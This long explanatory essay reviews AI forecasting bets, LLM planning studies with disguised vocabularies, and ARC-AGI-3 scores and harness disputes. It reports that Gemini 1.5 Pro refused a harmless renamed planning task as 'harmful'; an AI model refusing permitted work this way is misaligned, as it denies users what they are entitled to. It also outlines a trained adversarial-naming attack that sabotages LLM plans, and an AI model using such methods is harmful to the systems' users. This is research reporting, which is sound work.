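| Make scientific discoveries | "Nobel-caliber", little or no human involvement |
| Convert proofs into checkable form | "arbitrary" proofs |

If p is Brundage's chance of winning, he breaks even when

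2,000 × p = 20,000 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 10/11, or about 91%. Marcus needs only a 9% chance, and the terms warn readers not to infer his confidence from the odds. Both men also promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charity. That leaves the break-even point where it was but makes losing much less painful. Brundage's willingness to bet is therefore weaker evidence that he was 91% sure than it would be if he stood to lose the money itself.

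Forecasters were far less confident than that. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. At those odds, his expected loss was about $16,000.

Brundage's main problem is the three prize-level tasks. He needs eight of the ten tasks to win, so AI must produce at least one of a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay or a Nobel-caliber discovery. If it fails one of the other seven tasks, he needs two of the three. If AI has a 95% chance at each of the seven and an even chance at each of the three, all independent, Brundage wins about 74% of the time. To reach 91%, he would need about a 73% chance at each prize-level task. The tasks aren't really independent, so these figures are rough. A commenter told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal.

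The other terms help Brundage. The judges have to decide whether a task is feasible, even if nobody has done it, so AI doesn't fail a task just because no company saw money in trying it. They can assume about $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of work per task. Using the full allowance on all ten would take $10 million and nearly two years of one person's labor, which is a lot for a bet with $22,000 at stake. The judges will probably have to extrapolate from what companies and researchers have published instead. They must also decide how much tailoring to individual tasks is too much, because the terms rule out ten completely separate systems.

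### Reading, watching and not making things up

Reading a novel is the task AI has the strongest case for having passed. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review that graded forecasts about that year, said AI could "perhaps" pass it by then. Forecasters have long considered success nearly certain. Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions* stood at 99% in late 2024, with 402 forecasters, and the matching question about films was also at 99%. A play-money market, *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel*, was at 96% a few months later.

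None of these numbers is a test result. They also use a deadline of about 2030, and the market's creator, not Marcus, will judge the outcome. A real test would need novels too new to be in the training data, and the model could have no access to reviews, since it could otherwise repeat what critics had written. The judges would also have to decide what "reliably" means. A system that answers 98% of questions correctly is probably better than most people who have read the book once, but a strict judge could still fail it.

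The film task is harder than its 2022 version, which required only an accurate account of what was going on. The system must now know when to laugh and be able to summarize the film without spoilers, so a "yes" to the older forecasting question wouldn't show that a system could do the newer task.

Success at writing obituaries and legal briefs depends mostly on avoiding hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Marcus and Brundage's list forbids all invented court cases in briefs but only "obvious" inventions in obituaries. The two men later raised the standard for obituaries with a clarification requiring the length and quality of those in the New York Times. They had described four of the tasks as ones to expect of ordinary adults, but few ordinary adults could write an obituary that good.

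Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, gave an 85% chance that AI would write persuasive briefs without invented cases by the end of 2027. They are strong proponents, yet they gave this one task a lower probability than Brundage needs for the whole bet. Invented cases should be the easier part to fix, because a program can look up every citation in a legal database before anyone sees the brief, and the bet allows this kind of tailoring. A lookup won't catch a real case that the brief misdescribes, so the judges would have to assess those errors under "cogent" and "persuasive".

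Brundage could lose the bet on hallucination alone. The tasks involving films, obituaries and legal briefs all forbid making things up, and he can miss only two tasks overall. Ren and Khoja put the probability that hallucination would be more or less solved by the end of 2028, a year after Brundage's deadline, at 85%.

### Almost any video game

GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are the best evidence that models can learn new games quickly. But those games are small puzzles, and "almost any new video game" also covers fast 3D games that require real-time reactions. It isn't clear how many genres a system could fail at and still pass, or whether slow reactions should count against it. The bet also requires "original puzzles" set in the game's world, so a system that learned only a fixed route through a game would fail.

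### Ten thousand lines without a bug

Taken literally, "bug-free" is close to impossible. If a program has one bug per thousand lines on average, scattered at random, a program of 10,000 lines has about ten, and the chance that it has none is about 1 in 22,000. For a 90% chance of no bugs, the rate would have to be below one per 95,000 lines. The judges also couldn't easily confirm success, because testing can't show that no bugs are left.

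The creator of the market *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* called the original wording silly and untestable, and softened it. The softened version was at 80% in July 2025. A Metaculus question that kept the word "bug-free" was at 88% in October 2024. That is strangely high if the task is read literally, so forecasters were probably assuming lenient judging.

The July 2026 port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to the language Rust doesn't qualify under the bet's wording, even if nobody ever finds a bug in it. Bun is far longer than 10,000 lines, but Marcus and Brundage ask for a program built from an ordinary-language description or from conversations with a non-expert. Much of the difficulty in that kind of job lies in working out what the user wants. A port starts with a program that already works, so the old code defines what the new code should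 do, and the old tests can check it.

Ren and Khoja proposed a better test for this kind of work. An AI system must rewrite a well-established open-source project of more than 500,000 lines from C into Rust. The rewrite must pass all the project's existing tests, and after several months the open-source community must mostly agree that it still does what the original did. Ren and Khoja put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at 80%. Bun wouldn't count here either, because its developers wrote it mostly in Zig rather than C. Requiring several months of ordinary use is much more sensible than requiring "bug-free" code.

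Building a compiler, which translates code into instructions a computer can run, is closer to Marcus's task because the rules of a language like C are written largely in ordinary prose. Agents had built an imperfect C compiler by early 2026.

### Twenty proofs out of twenty

Mathematicians write proofs for one another and skip steps that any expert could fill in. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a strict language so that a program can check every step. The original task covered "arbitrary" proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the challenge's setup and discussed it with Davis, the bettors narrowed the task. The judges should use only proofs whose theorems and definitions are already in libraries of formal mathematics or can be added with a limited amount of further reading. They would test the system on 20 papers from different areas, and it would have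 to succeed on all 20.

The amendment makes each proof easier but sets a very strict pass mark. To have a 90% chance of getting all 20 right, a system has to succeed on about 99.5% of such papers. The market *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* requires success on only 75% of the proofs posted that year in the mathematics section of a large preprint site. A system with that success rate would get 20 out of 20 about once in 300 tries, so it could easily pass one test and fail the other, even though the market and the bet use nearly the same sentence from Marcus. The market's probability was 70% in September 2024.

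Formal proof has an advantage over the other tasks, because the checker rejects any faulty step and the system can keep trying until its budget runs out. But the checker can't verify that the formal version states the same theorem as the paper. A person has to confirm that, because the system could prove a slightly easier theorem instead.

### Prizes that nobody has to award

The judges will need to use their own taste, because a screenplay can be Oscar-caliber without winning an Oscar. Ren and Khoja gave a 70% chance that in early 2028 AI could write a full script roughly as good as that of a big-budget studio film, which is a lower standard. The bet also requires Pulitzer-caliber books in both fiction and nonfiction, and prizewinning nonfiction often depends on years of interviews and archive work. *hurtling through 2026*, an essay that scores its author's own forecasts, includes a related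 test of whether AI can turn a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure or visual novel that matches or beats a named favorite. The essay reports that this is "pretty clearly not met yet", but that verdict came from two AI models, which is weak evidence about literary quality.

Discovery may now be Brundage's best chance. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers. Even if the proof is correct, the judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science under the bet, and whether a researcher working with Claude amounts to "little or no human involvement".

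### How many are done?

Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. *2025 in AI predictions* marked the forecast correct. In September 2026 he wrote that the number AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero".

If success means dependable performance on every part of a task, "approximately zero" is defensible. A reader who asks only whether AI has ever done something similar would probably count novels, legal briefs and perhaps films, and could make a case for the proofs. Most of the difference between the two counts comes from "reliably", "bug-free", "almost any" and the bans on fabrication, which Marcus considers important conditions. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, including Marcus, trace the demand for robustness to a well-known 2007 definition of intelligence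 as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments.

However, the bet is more generous to AI than Marcus's verdict in one respect, because it covers what AI could do with $1 million of compute and some preparation. A chatbot's factual error in ordinary use is only weak evidence about that. The clearest public evidence for Brundage's side is still the odds he accepted in December 2024.

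Marcus is still more likely to win, because Brundage needs both lenient readings of several strict words in the bet and a prize-level success within about a year. But if Brundage loses because one proof in 20 failed and an obituary had a wrong date, that will be very little evidence that current methods have stalled.

### A bet with numbers in it

Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, did much more to pin down their terms. In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong had claimed a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was strongly overstated. They offered to bet up to $1,000, at even odds, that no more than one of seven events would happen by 1 January 2026:

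- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic fields.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on its first answer.
- AI shows that it can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A developer trains one model with more than 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware costing $1 billion at cloud-computing prices.
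- A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They also offered a version running to 2030, in which the other side would risk $3 for every $1 it could win. One person took each version.

They defined even vague words such as "reliably," which for the dishwashing robot meant an error rate below 1% over complete loading and unloading tests. An error was anything with a reasonable chance of breaking a dish. They also ruled out in advance any video that didn't report how often the robot malfunctioned. Marcus and Brundage use "reliably" twice without defining it numerically.

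Barnett and Besiroglu both conceded the bet long before its deadline of 1 January 2026. Barnett wrote in November 2022 that he would probably lose, and he conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Besiroglu conceded that December. At least one of the seven events had probably happened by the deadline, since *hurtling through 2026* notes that models won gold at the 2025 olympiad. In early 2025, Manifold's market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* put the pair's chance of winning at 8%.

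Barnett said he lost because his timelines had been too long and he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones. He said anyone who extended the existing trend on the benchmarks could have seen that he would lose unless progress slowed sharply. On MMLU, for example, random guessing already scores 25%, and scores were rising so fast that he later expected them to pass 90% within a few years. So the bet tested his knowledge of a few benchmarks as well as his view of AI.

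Some readers thought the terms didn't test the actual disagreement. The 2030 version made sense only for someone at least 75% sure that two of the events would happen, whereas the post had claimed only a 30% chance of something far more extreme. Barnett replied that the events fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give the events a much higher one. Another reader objected that an AI system could take over every government on Earth and still be unable to wash dishes.

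Others objected that people who expect a catastrophe gain nothing from being paid after it. One solution is for the skeptic to pay at the start and collect a larger sum later if the world is still there. The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used this arrangement for a bet of their own.

While the bet was still running, Barnett wrote that there was a huge gap between AI doing well on a few benchmarks and AI reshaping the economy. None of the bet's seven events measured that gap, so losing didn't commit him to thinking that AGI was close.

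## Can language models plan when familiar words are removed?

Scoring several of the tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet will depend on the judges' taste. Planning problems are much easier to score because a program can check every step of a plan. In 2023 GPT-4 solved about a third of the simple planning problems in one set, but almost none once researchers replaced the familiar words. By 2026 the best model in a much harder test solved only 6% fewer problems when random strings replaced the names.

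### A planning problem and its disguise

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy world of colored blocks called Blocksworld. In one example, the blue block is on top of the orange block, and the orange, red and yellow blocks are on the table. The goal is to put the orange block on top of the blue one.

Every planning problem has an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. For instance, a hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and the block is on the table with nothing on top of it. Afterwards the hand is holding the block, so the hand is no longer empty and the block is no longer on the table.

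The example has a four-step solution. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave the same problem to a model in three vocabularies:

| Plain names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| unstack blue from orange | feast b from c | wio5amhq7814n006 1 2 |
| put down blue | succumb b | kip9uw781pv62umn 1 |
| pick up orange | attack c | u64y1a9apusmslxb 2 |
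| stack orange on blue | overcome c from b | j4gv801gnu2it0yj 2 1 |

The facts get new names too. In the misleading version, "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony", and the goal is "object c craves object b". The prompt states all the rules in the new words, so the model has all the information needed to solve the problem.

A little set notation shows why the logic stays the same. If s is the set of facts that are currently true, an agent can take action a when all of its preconditions are in s. The new set of facts is then

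s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

where del(a) contains the facts that the action makes false and add(a) those it makes true. These rules depend only on which facts match, not on what anyone calls them. As long as the renaming is consistent and never gives two things the same name, a plan works in one version exactly when its translation works in the other.

### Why a collapse suggested retrieval

Planning researchers already had a disguised problem set called Mystery, which *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) credits to the computer scientist Drew McDermott. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, and his colleagues applied the same idea to Blocksworld and called the result Mystery Blocksworld.

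Their argument starts from classical planners, programs that search systematically for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Renaming doesn't affect these programs. If a language model also worked from the stated rules, it should still succeed after renaming, so a collapse suggests that it was retrieving familiar patterns about stacking blocks. In *Can LLMs Really Reason and Plan?*, a post for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati compared this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The question may once have revealed how a candidate reasons, but now it mostly reveals who has practiced old interview questions. He wrote that nothing in how language models are trained or used suggests they can do principled reasoning.

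A collapse alone doesn't justify such a strong conclusion. Most people would also make more mistakes if they had to keep track of "wio5amhq7814n006" instead of "unstack", though they can reason about blocks. Misleading names add a distraction. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the misleading version at all on the grounds that doing so would be harmful, presumably because of words like "attack" and "pain".

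Other evidence for retrieval is harder to explain away. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a dictionary for translating the misleading words back into ordinary Blocksworld, its success rate rose only to 10%. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky, 2024) describes a model that tended to ignore the disguised rules and answer with the original Blocksworld actions.

### From GPT-4 to o1-preview

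Kambhampati's group retested new models on 600 problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 steps to solve. The GPT-4 scores for disguised problems come from *PlanBench*, and the rest come from the 2024 paper.

| Model | Plain names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (one solved example in the prompt) | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B (no example) | 62.6% | 0.8% | not given |
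| o1-preview (no example) | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B is the strongest evidence for Kambhampati's argument. It solved far more of the plain problems than GPT-4 but almost none of the disguised ones, and only 3.5% of those even when given a solved example. If the model were better at planning in general, some of its improvement on the plain problems should have carried over to the disguised ones.

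OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from September 2024, broke this pattern. The researchers created the random-string version partly to check whether o1-preview had seen the published misleading version during training. Its score fell to 37.3%, but that is still far too high for a system that depends on familiar words. It did much worse on longer problems, solving only 23.6% of 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems that needed 20 to 40 steps, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28.

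Valmeekam and colleagues responded by calling earlier language models "approximate retrievers" and o1 an "approximate reasoner". They described o1 as fundamentally different from its predecessors and guessed that the difference came from reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning. This distinction preserves their claim about models trained mainly to predict text. Like Chollet's explanation of o3's success, however, it gives little support to skepticism about the current paradigm as a whole.

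### Language models against competition planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) describes a much harder test. It uses eight domains (types of problem, each with its own rules) from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 45 newly generated tasks in each, 360 in all. The domains include driving planetary rovers, running an elevator and making sandwiches for children with allergies. Some Blocksworld tasks have hundreds of blocks and need more than 1,000 steps.

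Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and an established validation program checked every plan. Corrêa and colleagues then replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings and repeated the test.

| System | Solved, plain names | Solved, random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
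| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks, was the best of the three classical planners compared. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than Scorpion Maidu when the tasks used plain names, and came within three tasks of it when those names were removed.

The classical planners had half an hour per task on one processor core, with 8 GiB of memory, and might well have solved more with greater resources. The totals also don't show how widely results varied between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 sandwich tasks, compared with 23 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 of the rover tasks, compared with 31 for Scorpion Maidu. The language models did best in domains where the same sequence of actions repeats. Each model attempted each task only once, so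 the scores don't measure how reliably it would solve that task.

The result should surprise some skeptics more than others. Someone who thought language models could only retrieve familiar wording should have considered 231 solved tasks out of 360 extremely unlikely. The result is less surprising on the view of Ruthenis, who expects reinforcement learning to produce tools that are reliable in fixed settings. Planning is the sort of skill this training should improve, because a program can grade the plans.

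### Did the model recognize the problems anyway?

Random strings hide the vocabulary of a problem but not its structure. When Corrêa and colleagues read the reasoning that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote out, they found that it regularly identified four of the disguised domains. It could tell, for instance, that a problem was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, from the way the actions fitted together. It never identified the other four. Their results make it possible to compare the two groups:

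| Domain | Recognized when disguised? | Plain names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | yes | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | yes | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | yes | 15 | 14 |
| Transport (deliveries) | yes | 30 | 34 |
| **Total** | **yes** | **104** | **97** |
| Childsnack (sandwiches) | no | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic (elevator) | no | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | no | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | no | 45 | 44 |
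| **Total** | **no** | **141** | **134** |

The model lost seven tasks in the domains it recognized and seven in the others. If it had kept its score by remembering how to solve the ones it recognized, it should have lost more in the others, so this is good evidence that recognition isn't the main explanation. However, the model solved four more Transport tasks with random names, probably by chance, and variation of that size could easily hide a modest benefit from recognition.

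The grouping is also somewhat doubtful because it relies on the model's written reasoning. Kambhampati has argued for several years that such reasoning is less than it appears to be, according to Marcus's essay *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM. A model could use what it had learned about elevator problems without writing that it had recognized one.

Recognizing Sokoban under random names is also quite different from the retrieval Kambhampati first described, because the model has to match the relations between actions and facts without any familiar words. A skeptic can still call this retrieval of a strategy instead of a phrase. But then the dispute is about how unfamiliar a problem's structure must be before the model fails, which renaming can't settle.

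### Renaming can still do damage

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It tested a model on 40 Blocksworld problems, replacing more and more of the names with meaningless ones. Success fell from 67.5% with plain names to 40% with all of them replaced. Since the problems were the same each time, the renaming is the obvious explanation for the drop.

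But the model was Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, and the researchers limited its output to 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used 65,536 tokens of reasoning on a single disguised task, 32 times that limit. It used far more on disguised tasks than on plain ones, so a tight limit is likely to matter most when the names are unfamiliar.

The size of the effect is uncertain even for Qwen. An appendix reports that the same model solved 30% of plain Blocksworld problems and 35% of a separate set of renamed ones, a result Debnath and colleagues could not explain. They did not test leading commercial models or make claims about them, so their result gives almost no reason to doubt the Gemini scores.

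*Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2026) presents a more serious challenge. Obadinma and Zhu trained a small language model to find names that make another model fail, instead of choosing names at random. The small model proposes a vocabulary and earns a reward if the target model's plan fails, with a bonus for names far in meaning from the originals. These names cut success by over 70%, even on fairly easy tasks, and the attack also worked on models with other designs. Obadinma and Zhu observed that the target models seemed to understand the disguised problem but then reasoned badly about it and corrected fewer of their mistakes.

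This is a worst case, found by searching for names that do harm, so it is little guide to how often a model would fail with ordinary unfamiliar names. It does show that language models' planning still depends partly on names, unlike that of classical planners. It may also matter for security, since anyone who can choose the labels in a system's input might be able to sabotage its plans.

### Plans of more than a thousand steps

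GPT-5's longest valid plan in Corrêa and colleagues' test had 1,729 steps. If errors are independent and can't be repaired, a system must average no more than about one error per 2,500 steps to have even a 50% chance of completing a plan that long. Two years earlier, o1-preview had failed most problems that needed 20 to 40 steps. *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple paper (Farajtabar and colleagues, 2025), had reported that accuracy collapsed completely on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi beyond a certain size.

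However, long plans aren't necessarily difficult. The 1,729-step plan was for an elevator that takes passengers to their floors, a task that can be solved by repeating one simple routine. This requires careful bookkeeping but very little search. Gemini 3.1 Pro often used a similarly safe routine in Blocksworld, putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) looked more closely at how Gemini 3 Pro does this. The number of reasoning tokens grew in proportion to the number of logical steps, which suggests that the model was working through the moves instead of looking up an answer. Its performance also stayed high when the problems were disguised. But the paper could not rule out that the model was applying the same pattern repeatedly. For the disagreement between Ruthenis and his commenter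 about long chains of reasoning, this is evidence that models can stay on track for a long time when the routine is simple, but much weaker evidence about problems that require a new idea at step 300.

### The remaining objections

Language models are an expensive way to plan. In 2024, running o1-preview on 100 Blocksworld problems cost $42.12, while Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. Corrêa and colleagues accept that language models still use orders of magnitude more energy. Cost and energy use are good reasons to prefer a classical planner for routine work, but they don't show whether language models can plan.

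Models also can't guarantee that a plan is correct. A validator can catch bad plans, but it can't determine whether a good one exists. This matters to a security analyst, for instance, who may want proof that no sequence of actions would let an attacker into a network. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 impossible problems, it correctly identified 27 as impossible and produced a complete but necessarily wrong plan for 54. Finding the shortest plan is harder than finding one that works, and classical planners still have a decisive advantage there.

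*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel et al., 2026) tested the component skills of planning, such as identifying which actions are possible in a given situation. With a few exceptions, the models scored below 65%. These scores may be compatible with the Gemini results, because a planner needs only one useful action at each step and could overlook many possible actions and still reach the goal. They suggest, however, that models that produce valid plans may have an incomplete grasp of the situation.

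Cost and guarantees matter less for the danger an agent might pose, because agents can use tools. Kambhampati's group considers language models very good at translating problems into the formal language that classical planners use. An agent could write its problem in that language and use Fast Downward to solve it. The harder part would be describing a real situation completely and accurately, and these tests provide that description for the model.

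Kambhampati appears to have turned to the models' reasoning and the programs that check their answers. In July 2026 he gave an invited talk called *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models*. In 2024 he and his co-authors described o1's gains as neither general nor robust. The later results make it much harder to maintain that the gains aren't general, at least for formal planning problems, but Obadinma and Zhu's attack still supports the claim that they aren't robust.

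### Problems invented after training

Corrêa and colleagues used new tasks, but the rules of all eight domains were public before the leading models were trained. A better test would use rules invented after training ended. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) partly meets this standard. It gave a small pre-trained model extra training on 40,000 problems from ten domains, then tested it on 500 problems from two others. Those two domains could still have appeared in the model's pre-training data.

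For a full test, researchers could write the new rules, use a classical planner to confirm that each task has a solution, and present every task with both plain and random names. They would also need to make sure that the new tasks were no harder than the familiar ones. A decades-old heuristic offers a convenient way to compare difficulty. It estimates the work remaining in a task as if no action ever undid anything, and Debnath and colleagues found that its estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the length of the shortest plan.

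If a model did much worse on the new domains than on old ones of equal difficulty, even with plain names, familiarity would explain a good part of its present success. If it did about equally well, even with random names, that would refute nearly all of the retrieval argument. Testers would have to keep the rules private until the test was over and write a new set for the next generation of models.

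## Can models master unfamiliar environments and learn on the job?

The ARC Prize Foundation has already tested models on private rules of this kind, using games instead of planning problems. Between March and September 2026 the best score on its test, ARC-AGI-3, rose from below 1% to nearly 100%, partly because of changes to the software around the models. But people can finish most of these games in a few minutes, so a high score is only weak evidence about whether an agent would get better at a job over several months, and there is much less evidence on that question.

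### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

In a 2019 paper, Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill alone can mislead, because a developer can produce it with enough training. By this definition, a program that plays decent chess after ten practice games is more intelligent than one that plays brilliantly after ten million. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the newest test, similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

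Measuring this requires tasks that nobody has practiced and that need little background knowledge. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of colored grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker must apply the rule to a new grid. The rules rely only on "core knowledge", basic ideas such as object persistence and symmetry. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but required more steps of reasoning, and people's average solving time rose from about 30 seconds to about 300.

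### What a player has to work out

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games played on a 64-by-64 grid. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The models are told only that they are playing a game and should try to win, not what the controls do or what counts as winning.

In one game, s5i5, the player uses controls on the grid to rotate colored mechanisms and change their lengths. Another, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to try things, watch what changes, guess the goal and then plan a route to it. The first level is a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. Luck doesn't help much either, because the designers checked that a million random steps would not beat any level after the first.

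The score for each completed level depends on how many actions the agent took:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the agent took, and h is the number taken by a roughly median person among those who completed the level the first time they played the game. An agent that takes fewer actions than h can earn slightly more than full marks on a level. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first.

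An agent that completes the first three of five levels as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. An agent that completes all five but takes twice as many actions as a person scores only 25%. A score of 30% therefore doesn't mean a system won 30% of the games.

Whether a model has reached "human level" on these games depends a lot on which people it is compared with. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it, since the designers kept only games that met this standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games, while *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) uses a human baseline of 95.4 for the same games.

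### Three tests and their best scores

| Version | Released | Earlier results | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 75.7% (o3, December 2024); 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (contest winner, 2025) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, at launch) | 30.16% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026); 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

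*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that the contest winner worked under limits on computing resources. Its 24% therefore isn't directly comparable with the commercial models' scores. Two launch figures are in circulation for ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the foundation first compared models with the second-best of ten players, and the top score was Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.37%. By April it was using the more lenient median, and the top score was 0.50%.

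Most of the rise came in a few jumps. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto lists scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. He remarked that anyone extrapolating the trend would expect models to reach the maximum score by the end of the year. Opus 5 then nearly quadrupled Sol's record, and Astra doubled Opus 5's score within six weeks.

At Astra's launch, Brockman suggested that people would one day say AGI was created around that time, perhaps with that model (quoted in Live Science). Chollet moved his own AGI forecast earlier, but his co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

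### Why the harness made such a difference

The dispute over harnesses began before Astra. In July OpenAI complained that the official harness had handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had its past moves and brief notes, but once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software cut the oldest part. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 42 grids at most. A late level can take a person 50 moves, so the start of a level could be cut before Sol reached the end.

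OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called compaction, summarizes older material instead of deleting it. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

Chollet accepted much of the complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

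ARC Prize therefore ran Astra both ways. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface and lets it carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's two settings. These are some of the scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps for testing commercial models:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
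| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the comparable figure because the other models on its leaderboard also used the plain interface. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to win with only the notes it decides to keep. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On a fair comparison, Astra's 62.7% is still about eight times Sol's score.

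The 99.9% result is probably the better guide to what current methods can do. The adapter gives no hints about the games, and human players also keep their train of thought between moves. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra did far better with the adapter than it did at maximum effort without it. There should have been little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of the improvement presumably came from a better record of the game.

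Live Science describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers. Another company can't run its own model on OpenAI's memory system, but The Next Web points out that any developer can use these features with OpenAI's models. A more serious drawback is that outsiders can't read the reasoning the adapter preserves, so ARC Prize can confirm that Astra won but can see only part of how it did so.

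People have also written harnesses for particular games. With one from researchers at Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it otherwise failed completely, but still scored 0% on another. Software companies have since reported near-perfect results with older models. Strands Agents, for example, claims 99.95% for Opus 5. Such results mean little unless the games were private, because anyone can study the public ones. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

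Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, accuse OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the scores improve. The Next Web also cites Fortune's finding that OpenAI changed five published results after the launch. The complaint is reasonable for OpenAI's announcement but weaker for ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize ran both setups itself and published the scores for every level of effort.

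### Had the models been practicing?

The scoring formula counts only the moves a model makes during the test. It leaves out training, although by Chollet's definition a system that has practiced on millions of similar games should get less credit for winning. It also leaves out cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

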